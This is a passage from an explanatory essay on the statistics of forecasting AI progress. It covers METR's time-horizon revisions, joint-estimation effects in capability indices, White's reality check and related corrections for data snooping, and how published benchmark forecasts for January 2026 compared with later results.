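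Some readers treated the revision as news about AI. *METR Time Horizons* described METR's much faster estimates of progress as the most relevant part of the update, though some of the increase came only from the change of tasks. Newer figures can also replace older ones in people's memory. In November 2026, Newsroom America, summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reported that METR's original plot had shown a doubling every four months. The trend METR published in March 2025 had a doubling time of seven months.

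### A mistake in the formula

About five weeks after changing the tasks, METR changed the calculation. For each AI model, it looks for the horizon $h$ and the slope $\beta$ that make the recorded successes and failures most likely. Until March 3, 2026, its software actually maximized

$$10\,\ell(h,\beta) - \beta^2$$

where $\ell$ is the weighted log-likelihood, which measures how well the curve matches the results. The second term is a penalty, a common device (known as regularization) for preventing extreme estimates. Here it pulled $\beta$ towards zero and so made every curve flatter than the data warranted. METR corrected the mistake by raising the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

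A flatter curve moves strong and weak models in opposite directions. Rearranging METR's formula gives the horizon of a model that solves a share $p$ of tasks of length $t$:

$$\ln h = \ln t + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a strong model solves 90% of one-hour tasks. Its horizon is 9 hours if $\beta$ is 1, and 11.5 hours if the curve is flatter, with a $\beta$ of 0.9. A weak model that solves 10% of the same tasks has a horizon of 6.7 minutes if $\beta$ is 1 and 5.2 minutes if it is 0.9. The mistake therefore exaggerated growth, in this example from 81-fold to 132-fold. METR found that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

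The January revision steepened the trend, and the March correction flattened it a little. Analysts who downloaded the data in December, February and April would have run the same backtest on three different versions of it.

In the note that explained the mistake, METR also tried 11 other ways of fitting the success curve and several other changes. The effects were largest for Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model:

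| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all AI models | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Publicly available tasks left out | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Both of the last two changes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

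Counting every short task as a success lowers Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon by three hours, even though it improves the model's record. The model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

The effect of leaving out public tasks comes almost entirely from four machine-learning research tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Training on the published solutions could explain this, but Anthropic told METR it had not done so. METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

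The correction for human times addresses a bias in the suite's longest tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to be shorter than they look, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to no noise. It considers the result very uncertain.

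All the horizons in the table fall within METR's very wide 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Still, the lowest equals the horizon METR published for Claude Opus 4.5 in January, although the same treatment would probably lower that one too. Older models' horizons changed much less, and METR found that errors in human times made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. Like the output gap, the trend is least reliable at its newest end, and the newest points have the most influence on whether a straight line or an accelerating curve fits better.

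### Old scores that move when new models arrive

METR fits each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' horizons. But when METR hid one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results, its most accurate curve was the one that gave all AI models the same slope. With a shared slope, every new model changes the slope a little, and so changes the horizons of models that nobody has retested.

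The Epoch Capabilities Index links models much more closely because it estimates all model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together. A simplified index with two benchmarks, X and Y, illustrates this. It converts each score $p$ to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, treats the result as the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, and sets Y's difficulty to zero.

- Model A took only X and scored 50%, so its capability equals X's difficulty, whatever that is.
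- Model B scored 73% on Y, which gives it a capability of 1, and 50% on X, which puts X's difficulty at 1. Model A therefore also has a capability of 1.
- A new model then scores 95% on Y and 50% on X, which implies that X's difficulty is 3.

The best compromise between the two sets of results puts X's difficulty at 2. Model A's capability rises from 1 to 2 and model B's from 1 to 1.5, so A now ranks above B, although nobody has retested either model.

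Chatbot Arena, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*, has the same property. Visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a joint fit turns all the votes into ratings $R$ on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

If models A and B win equally often against each other, their ratings are equal. Suppose a new model then beats A in 64% of votes and B in 76%, with the same number of votes for each pair. The new votes alone would put A 100 points above B. Fitting all the votes together gives a gap of about 30 points, even though the votes between A and B have not changed.

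If these formulas described AI models perfectly, new results would only make the old estimates more precise. Systematic shifts occur when the formulas are wrong, for example because a model is good at coding and poor with images. A backtest of the index from June 2024 avoids this hindsight only if the analyst refits the index at each forecast origin, using only scores published by then. Cutting off the current index at each origin instead repeats the mistake of using the final output gap.

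### Two reanalyses from late 2026

Two independent studies have since checked METR's trend, and they differ on which parts of it are fragile. ErnestScribbler's analysis of November 29, 2026, focused on how long humans take to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exactly known. Including the uncertainty in these times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. METR averages only successful human attempts, and accounting for failed ones raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower all the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

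The doubling time still changed by less than 10%. This is expected if the errors are similar at all task lengths, because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 moves the line up a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 moves the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by about five months. But ErnestScribbler varied only the treatment of human times. The change of tasks in January 2026 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, twice as much as any of these variations changed it.

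In October, Nguyen and Fithian changed the formula instead. METR had written in January that a spline, a flexible curve made of joined segments, would be better than its logistic curve, but that it had kept the logistic partly to make the method easy to understand. In March, METR tried a separate spline for each AI model, and the results were no better. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one spline to all the models together and tested it on families of tasks that they had left out of the fit. It beat the best of METR's logistic versions on all 12 measures of accuracy.

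The spline greatly changes the horizons of the six models between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the methods give nearly the same horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to human time, and after rescaling it matched METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). They do not dispute the exponential growth. However, their method reintroduces the problem of joint estimation, because GPT-4's new horizon depends on a spline that they fitted partly to results from 2026 models.

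The rapid, roughly exponential rise holds up under all these revisions. Growth since 2023 also remains faster than growth since 2019, but the size of the difference changes. On METR's old tasks the doubling time since 2023 was 16% shorter than the long-run figure, and on the new tasks it was 33% shorter. An individual horizon is reliable only to within a factor of about two, so if a backtest separates two curves by less than that near the end of the record, the next revision could change which curve wins.

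Epoch AI's April 2026 backtest is vulnerable to this problem because it used METR's newer figures for forecast origins as early as January 2024. METR has published both sets of estimates, so Epoch AI could run the same eight curves on the older set and see how much of the acceleration remains. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which uses much longer and more open-ended tasks, adds another version to compare.

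## Correcting for the number of specifications tried: White's reality check

The choices described so far include five curves, two start years and two ways of selecting models, which combine to make 20 specifications. The best of the 20 will look good even if none of them is useful. It will tend to look better the more specifications the analyst tries, so a statistician who knows which ones the analyst tried can correct for this.

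### The arithmetic of a search

Suppose that none of the 20 specifications really forecasts better than a simple reference forecast, and that their results are independent. For each one, the analyst averages its gain in accuracy over the reference forecast and divides by the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in that average. The result is a z-score. A useless specification has only a 5% chance of a z-score above 1.645, which is why analysts often use that threshold. But the chance that at least one of the 20 exceeds it is

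$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

On average, the best of 20 useless specifications has a z-score of 1.87, so a "significant" winner is the normal result of such a search. If the best z-score is 2.1, a table of the normal distribution gives a p-value (the chance that a useless specification would do at least this well) of 0.0179. That is correct for a specification chosen in advance. For the best of 20 it is

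$$1 - (1 - 0.0179)^{20} = 0.30$$

To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5% for the whole search, the analyst would have to demand a z-score of 2.80.

The Bonferroni method, a common shortcut, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of specifications tried, which here gives 0.36. It works no matter how the specifications are related, but it is too strict when they are similar, as curves fitted to the same few points are. White's reality check accounts for this similarity.

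### The procedure

White uses $n$ forecast origins to test the hypothesis that the best of the $l$ specifications searched is no better than the reference forecast.

1. At each origin $t$, the analyst subtracts the loss of specification $k$ (its squared error, for example) from the loss of the reference forecast. The result, $f_{k,t}$, is positive when the specification did better.
2. The analyst averages these differences over all origins to get $\bar f_k$. The test statistic is the largest scaled average:

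$$V = \max_{k=1,\dots,l} \sqrt{n}\,\bar f_k$$

3. The analyst makes up an alternative history by drawing $n$ origins from the real ones, with repeats allowed. The first origin is random. After that, the analyst jumps to a new random origin with probability $q$ and otherwise takes the next one in order, going back to the first after the last. This is the stationary bootstrap. It produces blocks that average $1/q$ origins, because a forecast that was too low at one origin is often too low at the next.
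4. From the same drawn origins, the analyst calculates a new average $\bar f^*_k$ for every specification, subtracts the real average, and again takes the largest:

$$V^* = \max_{k=1,\dots,l} \sqrt{n}\,(\bar f^*_k - \bar f_k)$$

5. The analyst repeats steps 3 and 4 many times, usually 500 or 1,000. The p-value is the share of draws in which $V^*$ is larger than $V$.

The subtraction in step 4, called recentring, imposes the hypothesis under test. The real averages include any skill the specifications have, so subtracting them leaves only chance variation. The draws therefore show how large the best result tends to be when every specification is exactly as good as the reference forecast.

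White proves that, under certain conditions, the analyst can use just the losses from the original backtest, without refitting any curves for the alternative histories.

### One draw by hand

In an invented backtest with six forecast origins, an analyst compares curves A, B and C with a reference forecast. Each entry is the reference forecast's squared error minus the curve's.

| Curve | Origin 1 | Origin 2 | Origin 3 | Origin 4 | Origin 5 | Origin 6 | Average |
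|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | −4 | −10 | −1 | −4 | 2 | −7 | −4 |

Curve A is the winner, and the test statistic is $V = \sqrt{6} \times 2 = 4.90$.

If $q$ is one half, a die and a coin are enough for a draw. The die shows 5, so the draw starts at origin 5. The coin lands on "continue", which adds origin 6. It then lands on "jump", and the die shows 3, which adds origin 3. Two more "continues" add origins 4 and 5, and a final jump adds origin 5 again. The drawn origins are 5, 6, 3, 4, 5 and 5.

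| Curve | Drawn values | Drawn average | Minus real average | Times $\sqrt{6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, 4, 0, 4, −2, −2 | 0.33 | −1.67 | −4.08 |
| B | −1, 2, 0, 2, −1, −1 | 0.17 | −0.83 | −2.04 |
| C | 2, −7, −1, −4, 2, 2 | −1.00 | 3.00 | 7.35 |

The largest value, 7.35, is above 4.90, so this draw counts against curve A. That value comes from curve C, which lost to the reference forecast even in this draw, but by 3 less than usual.

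When the differences at neighboring origins are unrelated, White sets $q$ to 1, so that every pick is made by rolling the die. There are then $6^6 = 46{,}656$ equally likely draws, few enough to count instead of sampling. If curve A were the only one tried, 1,343 draws would exceed 4.90, for a p-value of 0.029. Adding curve B leaves this count unchanged. Curve C adds another 3,635 draws, which raises the p-value to 0.107.

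### Why similar specifications cost less

Trying curve B does not increase the correction because its gains are always exactly half of curve A's. Whenever B does well by luck in a draw, A does better, so B never sets the maximum. The bootstrap accounts for this without estimating the correlations because it uses the same drawn origins for every curve.

Most real specifications are neither copies nor independent. For 20 useless specifications that are all equally correlated with each other, the expected best z-score is $1.87\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. The chance of a false alarm falls too:

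| Correlation between specifications | Expected best z-score | Chance that at least one exceeds 1.645 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 14% |
| 1 | 0 | 5% |

White's own example shows how much the correction matters. White tried to forecast the daily return of the S&P 500, an index of US share prices, on 758 days between 1991 and 1994. He took 29 indicators calculated from past prices and tried every model that uses exactly three of them, 3,654 in all. The best model predicted the direction of the market correctly on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for the reference forecast, which was the average past return. That result has a p-value of 0.0036 if the best model is treated as the only one tried, and 0.204 after correcting for all 3,654.

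If the 3,654 models had been independent, the corrected p-value would have been practically 1. The actual value, 0.204, is what about 63 independent models would have produced. When White scored the models by squared error instead, the correction raised the p-value from 0.107 to 0.367, as it would have for about four independent models. So trying thousands of variants of one idea can require a smaller correction than trying a few dozen different ideas.

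### A century of trading rules

The best-known use of the reality check is a test of technical trading rules, which base buying and selling only on past prices and trading volumes. An earlier study tested 26 of these rules on the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 1986, and every one beat holding cash. The researchers reported all 26, so they do not seem to have hidden any failures.

Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, argued that this was not enough. Investors had been trying out rules for a century, remembering those that had done well and forgetting the rest, so a researcher who tests a few popular rules is testing the winners of other people's search. To correct for that search, Sullivan and colleagues assembled the rules that investors might have tried. They took five families of rules from the older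 literature, such as buying when the price rises above its recent average, and varied the settings to get 7,846 rules. They included only kinds of rule that investors had already used during a substantial part of the period.

They also had ten years of data that the earlier study had not used, and a second series, the price of futures contracts on the S&P 500, which are cheap to trade. For each period, they found the rule with the highest average return and calculated its p-value twice:

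| Data | Best rule's yearly return | p-value if it were the only rule | p-value for the best of 7,846 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 1897–1986 | 18.7% | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Dow Jones, 1987–1996 | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

The results in the second and third rows look significant before the correction, but luck easily explains them after it. A hold-out period doesn't prevent this problem if the analyst searches it for a new best-performing specification.

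The best rule in the first row remained statistically significant after the correction for 7,846 attempts because 90 years of daily data provided strong enough evidence. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain its success before 1987. But from 1987 to 1996 the rule, which follows the average price of the last five days, earned only 2.8% a year, with a p-value of 0.322.

Some of the best rule's advantage may never have been available to investors. The best rule over the full century required about 63 trades a year and would have lost its whole advantage at a cost of 0.27% per trade. When Sullivan and colleagues delayed each trade until one day after the signal, the best return fell from 17.2% to 7.8% a year. The reality check can't detect problems of this kind because it treats the measure of success as given. Similarly, it could show that one curve really did forecast METR's time horizons better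 than another, but not that time horizons measure AI progress well or that the same curve will keep forecasting better.

### What later tests repair

Curve C was much worse than the reference forecast, yet including it more than tripled the p-value. This is a weakness in White's procedure. An analyst could lose the evidence for a good specification by adding bad ones, and a rival could add them to discredit it.

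The economist Peter Hansen's test for superior predictive ability changes White's reality check in two ways. It divides each average by its standard error, so that an erratic specification no longer dominates the maximum. In the example, this reduces the p-value from 0.107 to 0.069. It also stops treating clearly inferior specifications as equal to the reference forecast, by not recentring any whose average is more than $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ standard errors below zero. With six origins the cut-off is 1.08 standard errors, and curve C's average is 2.5 standard errors below zero. C then can't exceed A in any draw, and the p-value falls back to 0.029.

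Neither test shows which of the other specifications also beat the reference forecast. Romano and Wolf (2005) solved this in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* by repeating the test in rounds, each time removing the specifications that passed and calculating a new threshold for the rest. The threshold falls because the maximum of a smaller group tends to be lower. With 20 independent specifications, the first threshold is 2.80. If five pass, the threshold for the remaining 15 is about 2.71, so a specification with a z-score of 2.75 fails the first round and passes the second. The chance of even one false winner stays at 5% or below.

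Romano and Wolf applied the method to 105 hedge funds with 147 months of returns, using the risk-free interest rate as the reference. When they compared raw average returns, no fund passed. When they divided each average by its standard error, six funds passed in the first round and a seventh in the second. The ten funds with the highest raw averages and the ten with the highest scaled averages did not overlap.

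Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason devised the model confidence set for cases where no forecast is a natural reference. The procedure starts with all the specifications and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the procedure drops the worst specification and tests again, stopping when the test no longer rejects. The surviving set contains the best specification with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. When the data are poor, the set is large, which reflects the uncertainty better than naming a single winner would.

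Clark and McCracken have studied the problem of nested models, which directly affects AI trends. One model is nested in another if it is a special case of the other, as a straight line is a quadratic with no curvature. In Epoch AI's backtest, the straight line is a special or limiting case of all seven other models. The hyperbola, for example, approaches a line as the date at which it reaches infinity moves further into the future.

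Nesting creates two difficulties. If the true trend is a line, the two forecasts become identical as the fitting data grow, and the normal approximation behind White's test breaks down. In small samples, the larger model is also at a disadvantage because it estimates a parameter whose true value is zero. Suppose the true trend is a straight line with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and each model forecasts one step ahead from ten evenly spaced observations. The expected squared error is $1.47\sigma^2$ for a fitted line and $2.38\sigma^2$ for a fitted quadratic. A quadratic that only ties with the line has therefore done better than expected if there were no curvature. Clark and McCracken handle nesting with another kind of bootstrap, which generates artificial records from the smaller model and refits every model to them.

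### The probability of backtest overfitting

The tests so far check whether the winner beats a reference forecast. Bailey and colleagues instead estimate how often picking the winner of a backtest leads to a poor choice. They cut the record into an even number of equal blocks, choose the best specification on half of them, and rank it against the others on the remaining half. They repeat this for every possible way of choosing half the blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the chosen specification ranks below the median on the remaining half.

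In the invented table, each origin is a block, the candidates are the reference forecast and curves A, B and C, and there are 20 ways to choose three origins out of six. In 18 of them, curve A is best on both the chosen half and the other half. The other two choices are origins 2, 4 and 6, where A wins easily but comes third of four on the remaining origins, and origins 1, 3 and 5, where the reference forecast wins but comes third on the remaining origins. The probability of overfitting is therefore 2 in 20, or 10%.

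The method needs no reference forecast and no assumption about the shape of the errors. But it ignores time order, so in many splits the analyst chooses a specification with later data and checks it on earlier data. This does little harm if the same specification tends to perform best throughout the record, but for AI trends the dispute is about whether the best curve changed in 2024.

### Too few frontier models

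None of the corrections can make up for a lack of data, and there is little data on AI trends. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, 18 models set a new overall record between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Thirteen of them came out after June 2024, the first origin in Epoch AI's backtest, and two of those came out after Epoch AI published it. The backtest of the record-setting models therefore had roughly a dozen origins.

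A dozen origins provide little evidence, as a short calculation shows. Suppose one specification is better than the reference forecast, and its average gain is half as large as the gain's typical variation from origin to origin. Suppose also that the other specifications are useless and that all the specifications are independent. The better one would beat the reference forecast at about 69% of origins.

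| Specifications tried | z-score needed | Chance that the good one passes, with 12 origins | Origins needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 53% | 25 |
| 7 | 2.44 | 24% | 43 |
| 20 | 2.80 | 14% | 53 |
| 100 | 3.28 | 6% | 68 |

Epoch AI compared a straight line with seven rival curves, so a test like this would usually miss a curve that really was better. Because its curves resemble one another, trying several weakens the test less than the table shows. But an analyst who tried only one curve would still have only about an even chance of detecting a real improvement. At the recent pace of about seven record-setting models a year, accumulating 43 origins would take roughly four more years.

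Only a very large lead would pass. If a useless specification is equally likely to win or lose at each origin, it has a 1 in 4,096 chance of winning at all 12. When the best of 20 specifications wins at all 12, the p-value is 0.005. For 11 or more wins, it is 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The periods used to score each origin also overlap. Epoch AI's main measure averages the errors on all models released within six months of each origin, so one surprising model affects the scores at several origins. Only three complete six-month periods that don't overlap fit between June 2024 and the spring of 2026.

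The case for separate reasoning and non-reasoning lines depends largely on a single event, the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Resampling the origins treats each one as separate evidence, but they mostly reflect the same jump. White's procedure also assumes that the loss differences behave the same way throughout the record. That assumption fails if growth is speeding up, because a straight line then falls further behind over time.

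Simulations by Romano and Wolf suggest that such conditions can cause false alarms as well as missed discoveries. They generated 200 observations, each related to the one before, for 40 strategies that were no better than the reference. A test on raw averages, designed to give a false alarm 10% of the time, did so 15% to 18% of the time. Dividing the averages by their standard errors lowered the rate to between 5% and 7%. An AI backtest has far fewer than 200 observations, so an analyst can't rely on even a small bootstrap p-value.

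A high p-value from so few origins is no evidence for the straight line either. It means that the data can't separate the candidates.

### Nobody has the full list

The correction also requires a record of everything that people tried. White illustrates the reason with an old swindle. A newsletter writer tells half of a large group that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then does the same each week with only those who received the correct prediction. If the writer starts with 10,240 people, ten of them will have received ten correct predictions in a row after ten weeks. They can't tell from their own letters that this is luck, because the evidence is in the letters that other people received.

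Epoch AI's published search produced 960 average errors. For each of its four measures, it prepared the data in four ways and, for two of these, calculated errors by two methods, which makes six combinations per measure. It tested eight curves at five forecast horizons for each combination. It chose the six-month horizon beforehand, which reduced the number that mattered to 192. Anyone with the errors at each forecast origin could run a reality check on all 192 specifications. Because the specifications are so similar, the penalty would be far smaller than for 192 independent ones.

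Before Epoch AI looked at METR's time horizons, other analysts had already fitted sigmoids, hyperbolas, one-off jumps and lines with a break to them. The forum post *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations* compares a straight line on the logarithmic scale with a quadratic, finds that the quadratic fits much better, and then tries a line with a break whose date the software chooses. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* also favours a line with a break, and later fits separate lines to models that reason step by step and models that don't. These are only the attempts that somebody posted. There is no record of the curves that people tried and dropped because they fitted badly, or rejected after a glance at the graph.

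White's procedure lets researchers continue each other's searches without revealing their models. To do so, a researcher needs the reference forecast and its data, the forecast origins, the settings of the random draws, and the largest statistic so far, both for the real data and for each draw. They then add their own specification and update these maximums. White presented this as a way for competitors to build on each other's work. AI forecasters could do the same if they agreed on one data vintage and one measure of error.

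For attempts that were not recorded, the best substitute is to construct the set of rules that people could plausibly have tried, as Sullivan and colleagues did. An analyst of AI trends could combine all the standard curves with every start year and every reasonable rule for choosing models. The correction would cover only searches within that set, so it would be too lenient if the set left out a kind of curve that people had tried. Sullivan and colleagues also required that investors had already used such rules during much of the period. That condition would exclude the reasoning split at any origin before September 2024.

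### What Epoch AI's stability check measures

Epoch AI used the leave-one-out analysis already described instead of a reality check. It calls this analysis an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

Removing one model at a time shows whether a ranking depends on a few data points. A curve that wins only when the analysis includes o1 deserves less trust than one that wins regardless. But this check doesn't show how likely it is that the best of eight equally good curves would lead by as much as the winner did. Estimating that requires considering other possible histories, in which luck could have favored another curve. The check produces a dozen versions of the same history, and any luck spread across the whole record is present in all of them.

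In the invented backtest, curve A ranks first whichever origin the analyst removes, so the leave-one-out check would select it as the only best curve. White's test, however, gives that result a p-value of 0.107. The coin example is more extreme, because removing any year leaves the lucky benchmarks' line perfectly straight. The linear forecast would pass the check as completely stable, even though the next coin toss is as uncertain as before.

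The forum author who was confused by METR's trend ran a rougher version of the same check. The author removed a random 20% of the points, repeated this a few thousand times, and counted how often a line with a break fitted better than a straight one according to the BIC. Each repetition reuses most of the same points, so together they provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Deleting points also can't correct for the author having chosen the broken line after seeing the bend in the full record.

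## How backtested methods fared on data that did not yet exist

White's correction estimates how much of a good backtest could be luck, but running the method on data that arrives later tests it directly. Finance has the largest record of such tests, because researchers have published many backtested ways of beating the market and new prices arrive every day.

### Trading strategies after the backtest

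*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) followed 97 variables that academic papers had used to predict share returns. It compared the returns from trading on each variable in three periods: the years that the original paper studied, the gap between the end of that paper's data and its publication, and the years after publication. On average, returns were 26% lower in the gap and 58% lower after publication than in the years originally studied. At those average declines, a return of 10% a year in the original study would fall to 7.4% and then 4.2%.

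The gap helps separate overfitting from a change in the market. Few investors knew about a variable before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop as the most that data snooping can explain. They attribute the remaining 32 points to investors who read the papers and traded on the pattern until it weakened. Better backtests would not have prevented that part of the drop.

Variables meant to predict the whole market have done badly too. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) re-examined 29 variables that recent papers had used to forecast how much more shares return than safe government debt. With data up to the end of 2021, more than a third were no longer statistically significant even on the data used to fit them. Half of the others forecast poorly in pseudo-out-of-sample tests.

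Backtested investment strategies show a similar decline in live trading. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2017) compared the backtests of 215 rule-based strategies with their live results. The median drop in the Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk, was 73%. The drop was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. This gap suggests overfitting, because a rule with more settings is easier to fit to past noise, while there is no obvious reason a change in the market would hurt complex rules most.

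Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, studied 888 strategies written by users of a trading platform. A strategy's Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more often a user had backtested a strategy, the further its later results fell short of the backtest.

Publishing a price pattern tends to erase it, but publishing an AI benchmark gives developers a target, which can make scores rise faster. AI results may therefore turn out above the forecast as easily as below it.

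### Six methods and 38 models

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested several ways of forecasting AI scores and published forecasts for January 2026. Readers can therefore compare a method's backtest with its later performance.

They tried six methods, each starting from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two methods go straight from there to the benchmark score. The other four first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score. One such measure is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, which comes from visitors' votes. The other, called PC-1, is the weighted mix of benchmark scores that captures most of the differences between models. With release date and Elo, the two steps are

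$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

where $x$ is the release date, $z$ the Elo rating and $y$ the benchmark score, from 0 to 1. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line to frontier models only, since they wanted to forecast the best score at each date. They fitted the S-curve to all the models, assuming that frontier models turn ability into scores in the same way as the others.

For the backtest they used 38 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results on six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They then ran an expanding-window backtest, starting with the oldest group and forecasting each of the other three in turn. Only frontier models counted towards the error, a root mean square on the 0-to-1 scale:

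| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method predicted from release date through PC-1, but Pimpale and colleagues used the second best, which predicted through Elo, for their real forecasts. They chose it because nearly all frontier models have an Elo rating, while many lack some of the benchmark scores that PC-1 needs. The researchers started from release dates because most developers no longer publish their models' training compute.

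Choosing a method for its data coverage gives some protection against luck, because the top-ranked method is the most likely to have benefited from it. The protection is only partial, since the chosen Elo method would presumably have been passed over if it had ranked fifth. The table also suggests that the errors are noisy. Both Elo methods use the same step from Elo to the score, yet the error is twice as large when the first step starts from training compute. The ranking seems to depend heavily on how well a line through a few frontier models happened to continue.

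### Hindsight in the setup

To keep later data out of PC-1 when testing it as a predictor, Pimpale and colleagues recalculated it at each forecast origin from the data available by then, and they left out the benchmark they were forecasting. They describe no such recalculation for Elo, so the early models' ratings may reflect votes that visitors cast after the forecast origin. They do acknowledge that a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool.

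The choice of benchmarks also introduces some hindsight. The leaderboard's second version and MMLU-Pro, one of its six tests, both date from 2024, so anyone forecasting from an earlier date would have had to use other tests. The sample of models is also selective, because it includes only those with an Elo rating.

A bigger weakness is that the six leaderboard benchmarks in the backtest mostly test how well a model answers questions and follows instructions, while the published forecasts are for agents that use tools to finish long tasks. Some of the test periods were also only two months long, whereas the forecasts extended almost a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues warn that they have little evidence about longer periods.

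### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues made forecasts for three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix, Cybench of tasks from security competitions, and RE-Bench of machine-learning research problems. RE-Bench scores are scaled so that 1 is the level of a human expert.

A model's score depends heavily on the software around it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the SWE-bench bugs with the simple tools that Pimpale and colleagues built, and 62.2% with the best public setup. They therefore made a low forecast for simple setups and a high one for the best public ones. For January 2026, the low and high forecasts were 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench. For RE-Bench they made only a low forecast, 0.73.

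People made forecasts for the same benchmarks at about the same time. AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked its readers to predict the best scores at the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI has compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
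| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% (high) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% (high) | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 (low) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

The high forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. There was no high forecast for RE-Bench, and the low forecast was 0.40 below the final score of 1.13, which covers only five of the seven tasks. Dividing the RE-Bench miss by 1.67, which Pimpale and colleagues took as the highest possible score, puts all three misses on the backtest's scale. The root mean square of the misses is 0.17, almost twice the backtested error of 0.095. Without RE-Bench, it is 0.12.

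The live errors were therefore larger than the backtested ones, as in finance, but the reason is unclear. Hindsight may have made the backtested errors too small. The live forecasts were also made further ahead, and forecasts usually get worse with distance. In addition, reasoning models arrived just before the forecasts, and Pimpale and colleagues said that their method did not account for them and might be too cautious. McLean and Pontiff could separate such causes because they had 97 variables and a gap before publication, but three benchmarks are too few for that.

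The formula still did better than a forecast of no change. OpenAI's o3 reached 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified in December 2024, so that forecast would have been 9 points too low. It would have been 47 points too low on Cybench and 0.52 on RE-Bench.

The formula and the survey also both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that many respondents guessed too low on Cybench because they did not extrapolate its trend, or because they thought AI companies would be reluctant to report strong hacking skills. Neither reason applies to the formula, which extends trends automatically, so Cybench scores may have risen unusually fast.

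Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, and found that at least one model has solved 87% of the problems. The S-curve that Pimpale and colleagues fitted assumes a maximum of 100%, which may be part of the reason their forecast was too high.

Pimpale and colleagues also estimated when models would reach certain scores. They expected expert level on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed that level by the end of 2025, a year before the central date but inside the interval. Because the interval spans nearly eight years, a result inside it is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

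### Where the survey did worse

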